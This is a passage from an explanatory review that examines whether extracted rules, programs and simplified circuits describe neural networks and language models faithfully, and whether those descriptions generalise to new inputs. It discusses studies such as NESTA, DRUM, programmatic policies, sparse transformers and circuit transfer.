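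Towell and Shavlik wanted their rules to be both accurate and faithful to the networks, so they measured accuracy and fidelity. On training examples, the M-of-N rules agreed with the networks 93% of the time for splice junctions and 99% for promoters. On the few examples the networks got wrong, agreement was only 31% and 10%, respectively. The plain if-then rules were less accurate and agreed with the networks less often overall, but they reproduced more of the networks' mistakes (38% and 24%).

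## Whether systems that learn rules generalise better, and whether the rules are the reason

Researchers can also skip extraction and build a system that learns rules from the start. They can then compare its accuracy with that of a neural system trained on the same task. In published comparisons, the rule learner is often much more accurate, especially on inputs unlike the training data. But the two systems usually differ in more than whether they learn rules, and those other differences may explain much of the gap in accuracy.

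### Tidying a house full of unfamiliar objects

One of the widest margins comes from TextWorld Commonsense, a text game in which the player reads descriptions of a messy house and types commands to put each object where it belongs, such as a shirt in the wardrobe. Some test games rearrange the objects from the training games, while others use objects that never appeared in training.

Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Symbolic Rules over Abstract Meaning Representations for Textual Reinforcement Learning*, built NESTA, an agent for this game. It has a parser, a rule learner and a pruner. The parser turns each sentence into simple facts, such as where a golf shoe is located. The rule learner learns when to use each verb in the game. One of its rules, in plain words, is "put x in y if you are carrying x and x belongs in y". The rule isn't tied to particular objects,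 so it can apply to ones the agent has never encountered.

The pruner removes verbs that don't help. "Examine" produces a description of an object but never earns reward, whereas "take" earns nothing immediately but is necessary before "put". To tell such verbs apart, the pruner replays recorded games without a verb and drops it if the average reward stays the same.

The table shows scores on games with new objects, as a share of the maximum possible reward. The hard games have two rooms. Outlier rejection is an optional step that filters out noisy training examples.

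| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only network | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Best neural agent | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| NESTA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| NESTA with outlier rejection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

NESTA more than doubled the best neural score on hard games. It also outperformed a text-only network that had five times as much training. However, the best neural agent scored only 0.42 on hard games with familiar objects, and just 0.02 less with new ones. Its main weakness was solving hard games in new layouts, whatever objects they contained.

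### What the pruner and the supplied facts contribute

Pruning doesn't depend on rules, so Chaudhury and colleagues also added it to one of the neural agents. These are the scores on hard games with new objects.

| Agent | Without pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Neural agent | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| NESTA | 0.60 | 0.91 |

NESTA without pruning did better than a neural agent with pruning, but that agent wasn't the best neural one. The best neural agent scored 0.40, and nobody tested it with pruning. NESTA beat that score by 0.51 with pruning and by 0.20 without it, though its unpruned scores varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 0.15).

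NESTA also relied on facts supplied by the game, which comes with part of ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that includes where objects usually belong. The condition "x belongs in y" in the rule for "put" is a lookup in this database, so when a new object appears, the game provides the right destination and the rule only has to use it.

Some of the neural agents received the same database, but in numerical form, and had to learn from rewards how to use it. One of them scored 0.19 on hard games with new objects, no better than the text-only network, so having the facts was not enough. An agent whose building blocks already include "x belongs in y" has much less to learn.

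NESTA's parser was another advantage, because it had already been trained on a large amount of text. Chaudhury and colleagues say the neural agents had to use the same rewards to learn both to understand the game's language and to choose actions. None of these agents received the facts that NESTA's parser produced, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the rules from that of the parser.

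Kimura and colleagues' earlier text-game agent, whose rules came from high-weight connections, needed even more human help. Researchers had designed its predicates (the basic conditions that rules can mention) by hand for one game. No such predicates existed for TextWorld Commonsense, so Chaudhury and colleagues left that agent out of their comparison.

### NESTA's printed rules are readings of weights

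NESTA's rules look like ordinary logic in print, but the agent acts on a weighted version of them. For a rule with two conditions A and B, each between 0 (false) and 1 (true), the score is

score = β − w₁(1 − A) − w₂(1 − B)

where β, w₁ and w₂ are learned. Suppose β is 1, "you are carrying x" has a weight of 1, and "x belongs in y" has a weight of 0.6. An agent that is carrying a shirt then gives the wardrobe a score of 1 and the fridge a score of 0.4. NESTA divides each score by the total to get probabilities, so if these are the only two options, the fridge has a probability of 29%. The printed rule would exclude the fridge altogether.

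The printed rules are therefore read off the weights, a practice that advocates of rules warn about. Chaudhury and colleagues do not report how the printed rules score when run as strict logic without the weights, so the scores of 0.91 and 0.94 are for the weighted policy.

Reading the rules was still useful. In one training run, NESTA learned to take any object from any container, including objects already in the right place. Chaudhury and colleagues replaced this rule by hand with "take x from y if x does not belong in y". With new objects, the score on hard games rose from 0.85 to 1.00 and the average number of steps fell from 37.4 to 19.8. With familiar objects, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.88.

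Such a fault would be much harder to find and repair in an ordinary network. But a person wrote the rule that produced the perfect score, after the learner had failed to find it, and the test covered only one training run. The result shows that readable rules are easier to correct, but not that they generalise better.

### Rules that borrow from a dictionary

*EXPLORER* (Basu, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) describes another agent for these games, in which a neural network explores and a rule learner takes over wherever it has a suitable rule. The agent learns rules such as "put x in the fridge if x is an apple", with an exception for rotten apples. This rule doesn't cover oranges, so the agent uses WordNet, a database that groups words under broader terms, to widen "apple" to "fruit".

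The next table again shows scores with new objects. Basu and colleagues generated their own set of games, so the figures aren't comparable with NESTA's. The last row gives the range over three ways of using WordNet.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only network | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| EXPLORER without WordNet | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| EXPLORER with WordNet | 0.91–0.92 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.78–0.83 |

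EXPLORER did far better than the network on hard games but worse on medium ones. Basu and colleagues attribute the poor medium results to new locations that resembled old ones, such as a clothes-drier in place of a clothes-line. Widening the terms for locations produced many false matches. Widening the terms for objects could also go wrong. One learned rule, which had a low confidence score, was to put any "structure" in the fridge.

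WordNet accounts for a gain of at least 0.15 on both medium and hard games, so part of EXPLORER's ability to handle new objects comes from a database that people compiled. The rules helped on hard games even without WordNet. However, the neural network chooses the action whenever no rule applies or a rule suggests an impossible command, so the scores reflect the rules and the network together.

### Adding longer numbers

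A fairer comparison gives the neural systems the same hints as the rule learner. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this for the task of adding two numbers shown as images of handwritten digits. The training numbers had three digits and the test numbers had up to 20. The paper's system, NTOC, has a network that interprets the images and a logic circuit that learns weighted rules linking the network's output to the answer.

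NTOC and the neural systems all had to learn how to add, but they were first trained on 100 separate digit images and received the digits one column at a time from the right, as in written addition. This column-by-column input supplies much of the method, because only the carry has to pass from one column to the next.

The table shows how often the whole answer was right. Its last column gives an estimated error rate per column of digits, assuming that errors in different digit columns are independent. If each digit column is right with probability p, an answer with n digit columns is right with probability pⁿ.

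| System | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | Estimated error per column, 5 digits → 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 81.6% | 61.1% | 35.1% | 4.0% → 5.1% |
| Network with an external memory | 87.6% | 74.8% | 57.1% | 2.6% → 2.8% |
| NTOC | 91.2% | 82.9% | 68.6% | 1.8% → 1.9% |

A 20-digit sum has four times as many chances for a mistake as a five-digit sum, so accuracy falls with length even if the method of adding is perfect. NTOC's error rate per column hardly changes with length, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that it mostly went wrong by misreading digits. But the error rate per column of the network with an external memory hardly changes either. NTOC was more accurate at every length, but it didn't clearly generalise better to longer numbers.

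Misread digits don't explain the whole difference, though. When the test sums reused digit images from training, which the systems could read more easily, NTOC got 91.9% of the 20-digit sums right and the network with an external memory got 73.3%.

Liu and colleagues also tested how well the systems predicted the best next moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs. After training on five disks, NTOC was right on 86.1% of sequences with seven or nine disks, compared with 79.3% for the better of the two neural systems. When only the length of the sequences increased, the lead almost disappeared (94.8% against 94.6%). NTOC had also been trained to compare disk sizes before it was trained on the puzzle, and the best move depends on comparing the top disks.

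### Making one system exactly readable

The most direct way to isolate the effect of readable rules is to compare versions of one system that differ only in whether rules can describe them. The restricted versions of DRUM, the network that learns chain rules over knowledge graphs, nearly allow this. Plain rules exactly describe the MMDRUM version, which takes the largest contribution instead of adding contributions up as DRUM does. An intermediate version, SMDRUM, ignores how many times a rule matches but still adds up the contributions of its sub-models.

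Wang and colleagues trained all three systems on the same 13 datasets, with the same maximum rule length and the same number of sub-models. The test graphs could contain entities absent from training. The table gives F1 scores for some of the datasets. F1 is high only if most of the facts a system predicts are true and it finds most of the true facts.

| Dataset | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
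| NELL-995 V1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| WN18RR V2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| FB15k-237 V3 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 52.7 |
| NELL-995 V4 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

On seven of the 13 datasets, MMDRUM's score was within two points of DRUM's. It was 6 to 14 points lower on the four WN18RR datasets and 53.5 points lower on NELL-995 V1, where every fact it predicted was right but it found only 19% of the true ones. Some of the drop on NELL-995 V1 may come from a poor prediction threshold, because a measure that covers all thresholds fell less, from 84.4 to 66.9.

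SMDRUM helps show where the losses come from. On NELL-995 V1, almost all of the drop came from no longer adding up the sub-models, while on the WN18RR datasets, slightly more than half came from no longer counting matches. In both cases, the network had benefited from evidence that a plain chain rule can't express.

The exactly readable version was clearly better only on the Family dataset. Wang and colleagues noticed that many of the more complicated rules SMDRUM learned on Family were irrelevant, which suggests overfitting. Restricting a model to simple rules can therefore help when simple rules are enough, as they are for family relationships.

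All three versions can handle new entities because none of their chains mentions a particular person or thing. People often cite this ability as the reason for using rules, but DRUM has it too, even though plain rules can't describe DRUM exactly. Making the system exactly readable did not improve this ability and usually left accuracy unchanged or lower.

### Giving programs and networks the same view and the same incentives

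Similar claims are common for programs that control agents. A policy determines an agent's next action from what the agent observes. A programmatic policy is a short program of conditions and loops, which an algorithm finds by searching a small programming language. Several papers had reported that such programs work in new environments where neural policies fail. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparisons with simple changes to how the networks were trained.

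In a car-racing simulator, the original neural drivers had been faster than the programs on the training tracks but had crashed on every new track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded there because they drove more slowly. The reward for driving was

reward = β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track and the others penalise leaving its centre. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 makes speed less attractive relative to the penalties.

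With the lower value, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track. Of these, ten could also complete one new track and nine the other. On the harder training track, only four of 15 networks learned to complete a lap, but all four then managed both new tracks. The networks with the lower value were indeed slower, averaging 77 seconds a lap on the easier training track, compared with 54 for the original networks and 61 for the programs.

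This shows that networks can generalise on this task, but not that they do so as reliably as programs. The success rates leave out the many networks that never learned the training track, whereas the programs completed the new tracks in all three original runs. The conjecture that faster programs would also crash is untested, because nobody retrained the programs to drive faster.

The most striking reversal came from Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. The programs could check only the robot's immediate surroundings, such as whether the cell in front was clear, while one of the original networks saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simple network on the same local information as the programs, plus the robot's last action. All the policies learned on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids. The table shows their average scores on 100 × 100 grids, out of a maximum of 1.

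| Policy | Climb stairs | Escape maze | Top off markers | Mark four corners | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network, whole grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recurrent network, local view | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Simple network, local view and last action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The simple network did at least as well as the programs on all five tasks. An agent with a local view can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. A network that sees the whole grid can also pick up patterns that hold only on small grids. But the local view wasn't enough by itself, because the recurrent network had it too and mostly failed.

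The programming language accounted for part of the generalisation. Its designers chose the few observations a program could use, which excluded programs that depend on irrelevant details elsewhere on the grid. The search algorithm therefore never had to learn to ignore those details.

The results were less clear for a parking task, in which a car has to leave a gap that is narrower in the test than in training. The networks' average success rate fell from 86% in training to 18% in the test, and the programs' fell from 26% to 16%. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, but none of the 15 networks did. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a later paper by the same researchers, concludes that neural policies can match or exceed the programs on all three benchmarks.

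Rajabpour and colleagues don't rule out an advantage for programs. They also designed a maze with few walls, where an agent has to remember which cells it has visited. A search that used a language model to write Python programs found breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores outwards from the start. That program scored 1.00 on both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 grids, while a recurrent network scored 0.09 and 0.11.

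But the network had also failed on the small mazes, so the test shows that it couldn't learn the task, not that it learned the task and failed to generalise. The program also assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. And breadth-first search was almost certainly in the language model's training data, so the model may have produced the program more by recall than by learning from the maze.

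### When both sides have to learn

Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1990s about whether rules or networks are better models of the mind. Shultz (2001), in *Assessing Generalization in Connectionist and Rule-Based Models Under the Learning Constraint*, pointed out that those who credited rules with better generalisation often compared hand-written rules with networks that had to learn from examples. He required both rules and networks to be learned, and compared cascade-correlation, which adds units to a network as it trains, with C4.5, the decision-tree program that Craven and Shavlik had also used as a comparison. Each cell below gives accuracy on the training examples, then on new ones.

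| Task | Network | C4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two rows has more items? | 100% → 95% | 40% → 35% |
| Which of two numbers from 0 to 9 is larger? | 100% → 100% | 75% → 66% |
| The same, trained on 0 to 4 and tested on 5 to 9 | 100% → 99% | 56% → 40% |

The 40% in the last row is expected from how C4.5 works. It compares one number at a time with a cut-off taken from the training examples. After training on 0 to 4, it has no cut-off that separates 5 from 9, so it gives the same answer to all 25 test pairs. If that answer is "the first is larger", it is right for 10 of them. The network learned a boundary close to the line where the two numbers are equal, and this boundary continues beyond 4.

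C4.5 failed because its rules can't compare two inputs. When Shultz supplied the comparisons, for example whether the first row was longer than the second, C4.5 solved every training and test problem in the task with two rows. In another task, the programs had to recognise made-up sentences such as "ga ti ga", in which the first and last words are the same. C4.5 classified none of the new sentences correctly until the input stated which words matched. After that, one example of each pattern was enough, because the input already contained the solution.

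These results don't establish that networks generalise better than rules. Shultz tested only one method of each kind, and the network method was the main one in his own laboratory. He accepts that other rule learners might find more abstract rules. But his experiments show how much a rule learner's success can depend on the conditions it is given. Newer systems learn their rules, but researchers still choose the predicates, train the parser or design the language that limits the search. For example, NESTA's "x belongs in y" is a supplied comparison, much like the ones that helped C4.5 succeed.

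In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), who specialise in combining neural and symbolic methods, treat the idea that explicit rules improve generalisation as a hypothesis. They count Liu and colleagues' results among the encouraging ones, but only for "structured settings".

They also warn that a system can follow a correct rule while its symbols have the wrong meaning. Suppose a car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, since the car stops in both cases. An emergency vehicle that is allowed to cross red lights could then drive into pedestrians if it reuses the network, even though its rules require it to stop for them. Liu and colleagues faced a similar risk when training NTOC. If the circuit contained a rule that both digits are 0, the network could satisfy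 it by reading every image as a 0, so they changed the training objective to discourage this.

Marra and colleagues call for research on when explicit structure improves generalisation, and on how much the benefit depends on whether the encoded knowledge still holds in the new setting.

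## Whether rules and simplified descriptions of transformers hold on new inputs

Most of the networks discussed so far were small or designed to learn rules. Language models are transformers, which can have billions of weights and have no part designed to hold rules. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out nearly all the weights, so it could easily fail on unfamiliar text.

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP blocks, update these lists in turn. An attention head adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. It compares the current token's "query" with the "key" of each earlier token, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and mixes the earlier tokens' "values" in those proportions. An MLP block (a small network of ordinary layers)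 then processes each token's list separately, using thousands of neurons. After the last block, the model predicts the next token from the last token's list.

### Why one neuron takes part in many features

Many neurons in a transformer respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to interpret than if each neuron represented one feature, such as "inside a quotation". One proposed explanation is superposition, which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger, untangled network with few connections. In this account, the ordinary network has more features than neurons, so it stores each feature as a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron belongs to several patterns.

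For example, a network can store three features in two numbers. It represents feature A with the pattern (1, 0), B with (−0.5, 0.87) and C with (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are present, the network adds their patterns. To check for a feature, it multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's pattern, adds the results, and counts the feature as present if the total is positive.

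| Features present | Stored numbers | Check for A | Check for B | Check for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works as long as the three features never occur together. Neither number represents a single feature, so someone who reads the first number as "A" will be misled whenever B or C is present. This is the transformer version of the argument that learned weights are spread out. The network itself fails if a distribution shift makes all three features occur together.

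### Simplified transformers that match only on familiar data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified transformer still behaves like the original on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict closing brackets. For example, after "( [ ] {", the next closing bracket must be "}".

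The trained models seemed to work much like a human-written algorithm for this task. The first layer calculates the nesting depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer uses the depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The models were almost always right on new arrangements of brackets, but only about 75% accurate when the nesting was deeper than in training.

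Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most, which resembles a weight reading. They also replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical ones, much as Omlin and Giles grouped a network's states to extract automata. Finally, they gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token.

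With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Grouping the keys and queries had a similar effect. Both simplifications kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost some of the detail that separates a depth of four from a depth of six.

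The directions in which a network's internal state varies most aren't necessarily the ones that matter on harder inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example from a small network. Keeping the top two directions was enough to read an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

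By contrast, the version that gives all the attention to one token matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. It is the closest of the three to a strict rule and is another case of the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar loss of fidelity in transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The loss was largest for words that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one attention head, which seemed to copy such words, reduced agreement on them to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for the other languages. More deeply nested Java caused no clear loss, perhaps because other clues in human-written code also help predict the brackets.

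These results concern fidelity, and they are a problem for both high-weight feature attributions and rules. Keeping the strongest directions is similar to picking out high-weight features, and grouping internal states is a common first step in extracting rules. Both simplifications used a sample of training data, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that more varied data might reduce the loss of fidelity.

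### Rules and programs for attention heads

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted explicit rules from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. They first trained sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a list of the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Ideally, each pattern is one of the features that superposition mixed together. The rules predict when a feature in a head's output is active.

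The rules are of three types. Under a skip-gram rule, a feature is active when one item appears somewhere before another, such as "if" before "then". Under an absence rule, an item suppresses the feature. For example, one feature is active at "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. Attention shares add up to 100%, so "twitter" can suppress the feature by drawing attention away from "://". A counting rule depends on how often an item appears. For example, one feature tended to be more active when "games" appeared several times.

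To find skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues used the model's weights to select 10,000 candidate pairs for each feature. They then ranked the pairs either by weight or by how strongly each pair affected the feature on a small set of examples. Ranking by effect found more of the cases where the feature was active, and with fewer rules, but it also produced more false positives. The pairs with the highest weights therefore aren't always the most useful rules.

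Most features could be described well with about 100 skip-gram rules each, though the rules fitted later layers less closely. Each head had a dictionary of 2,048 features, so describing the attention heads alone at that rate could take up to 29 million rules.

The test was also fairly easy. The positive examples were the texts that activated a feature most strongly, and the negative ones were random texts in which it was inactive. Random texts contain few near misses, so the test would seldom detect a rule that applies too widely. All the texts came from the same source, so the test doesn't measure fidelity under distribution shift.

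In an experiment with absence rules, Friedman and colleagues found a possible distractor for most features, meaning an item that could suppress the feature as "twitter" does. Distractors occurred in only 5% to 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule. When they added a distractor to the start of matching texts, the feature became less active, and more copies reduced its activity further. A skip-gram rule alone would predict no change, so its precision would probably fall if the inputs shifted to texts with many distractors.

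*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes attention heads with short Python programs. A language model writes programs that try to reproduce a head's attention pattern, and the researchers keep those that predict it best on held-out inputs. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, with a median overlap of up to 70% between the predicted and actual attention. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by 16% in the best case. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so this is like going from 10 options to 11.6.

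The models also kept their performance on several question-answering tests. This supports the case for rules on both fidelity and task accuracy, but three quarters of the heads and all the MLP blocks were still neural, and some of them may have compensated for the programs' mistakes.

Small transformers trained on a single task sometimes contain a complete program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts these programs in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The transformers that still worked on longer inputs often contained a simple program. This result links compact rules to task accuracy on new inputs, but the paper leaves open whether language models, which learn many tasks at once, contain similar programs.

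### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Subtraction has a short, exact rule, so it is a good test of whether a language model has learned a rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how Llama3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different prompt and measured how much the answer's probability changed. The components with the largest effects formed a circuit (a subnetwork) for arithmetic.

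They measured the circuit's faithfulness by fixing every component outside it at its average activity. Faithfulness compares how strongly the circuit and the full model favour the right answer, whereas fidelity, as defined earlier, counts how often their outputs agree. The circuit scored 0.96 out of 1. In the MLP blocks of the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness.

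Most of these neurons followed simple partial rules. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern, although they counted an overlap of just over 60% as a match.

The partial rules determine the answer only in combination. Suppose one rule adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number from 140 to 165. Then 158 gets three points and every other number gets at most two. This resembles the network that needed four of its ten rules to fire.

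Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching off all the neurons that followed one type of rule. On prompts where that rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. The model could often still answer correctly because other rules also supported the right number.

Another comparison used 50 prompts that the model got right and 50 that it got wrong. More of the partial rules applied to the prompts it got wrong, but the neurons gave the correct number slightly less total support on those prompts. A list of the rules' conditions without their strengths would therefore not show which sums the model gets wrong.

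This is evidence against short rules as explanations of the model. The ordinary rule for subtraction is always correct, so it never predicts the model's mistakes. The result doesn't favour a short list of top neurons either, since the answer depends on many of them. The tests only used numbers up to 1,000, each of which these models treat as a single token. Models that read one digit at a time might learn something closer to written subtraction.

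### Training transformers with mostly zero weights

Developers can also try to prevent a network from spreading each feature across many neurons during training. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which discouraged this spreading.

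They gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model was held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

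Another circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and predicts two if the average is above a threshold. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Input | Opening brackets / tokens | Average | Model predicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 / 10 | 0.10 | one | one |
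| Short nested list | 2 / 10 | 0.20 | two | two |
| Long nested list | 2 / 40 | 0.05 | one | two |
| Simple list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 / 12 | 0.17 | two | one |

Gao and colleagues correctly predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and confirmed them in the full model. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. The confirmed predictions are some of the best evidence that a readable description can closely match a model's behaviour under distribution shift. The description matched because it included the averaging. The rule "close as many brackets as are open" solves the task better but would have predicted neither mistake.

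However, Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple for close examination, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit had hundreds of connections to the rest of the network. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar capability, and making a model of a given size sparser reduces its capability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

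A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have individually understandable roles, far more than in ordinary models. As with the restricted version of DRUM, developers can get readable weights by building the model for them, but the model performs worse. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark's type and transferred the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They call this result preliminary.

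### Whether a circuit found on one prompt applies to others

Researchers often explain an ordinary model's answer to one prompt with an attribution graph, a diagram showing which internal features contributed to which others and to the output. The usual method replaces the model's MLP blocks with transcoders, which are trained to give similar outputs using more readable features. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found that models with transcoders stayed within 4.7 points of the original models' task accuracy on altered prompts, but this figure doesn't measure the transcoders' fidelity to the original models.

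*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives an example in which the model Gemma-2-2B received the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" and predicted "Fork". The attribution graph contained features for rivers and streams, although the prompt didn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The graph suggests how the model reached "Fork", but it doesn't show which other prompts would activate the same features.

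Graphs for different prompts seem to overlap only partly. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment across 100 prompts. A core of features recurred across prompts, while the outer parts of the graphs varied.

How much recurs across prompts also depends on the size of the components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, selected the highest-scoring 10% of components for each prompt in six tasks, then measured what share of these were also selected for at least half of the task's prompts. The median share was 88.6% when the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

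The high figure has limited significance because the circuits for different tasks mostly shared the same heads and blocks. Switching off another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as switching off the task's own circuit, and the average difference was 0.7 points. The choice of attribution method also affected which components a circuit contained more than the task did. Circuits found by two methods for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while circuits found by one of those methods for two different tasks shared 56%.

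Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested transfer more directly. They wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. For each version, they built a circuit from the 5% of connections with the highest attributions, then measured the circuit's faithfulness on another version. The table counts pairs of versions across three models.

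| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which person received something? | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in a given box? | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 272 transfers, counting each direction separately, 172 succeeded. Most of the pairs came from the box task, so the total is weak evidence about tasks in general. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

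Finding the circuit with more varied prompts can hide this problem. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box questions and obtained a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but most of its connections came from the separate circuits for the two tasks. So a circuit can have high faithfulness on varied prompts without describing one general mechanism.

The same components can do different things on different prompts. Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that models reused components across languages to identify which person a sentence referred to, but the signals between those components were often language-specific. A higher faithfulness score also doesn't guarantee a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size found by the same method. In one group of pairs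 where the faithfulness ranking was wrong, the circuit with the higher score performed on average 11.75 points worse on held-out prompts.

These circuits consist of the parts with the highest attributions, so their failures are evidence against explanations based on high-weight attributions. But none of these experiments tested whether explicit rules taken from the same prompts would transfer better.

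### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

An explicit rule can also help predict whether a language model will answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model has to judge whether an item's price lies between two limits. The rule has two intermediate steps, which check whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. The researchers looked for the parts of the model's internal state that carry the results of such steps.

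In one study, the most successful method, counterfactual simulation, takes an intermediate result the model computed for a new prompt and copies it into the model's processing of familiar prompts. If the answers change in line with the rule, the method predicts that the model will answer the new prompt correctly. If they don't, the model probably hasn't computed that step correctly.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two methods that don't use the rule. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. The other trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise correct answers from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The table shows the probability that each method scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The confidence column gives the best result from four versions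 of that method.

| Task | Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits | different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which person received something? | names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
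| Multiple-choice exams | distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

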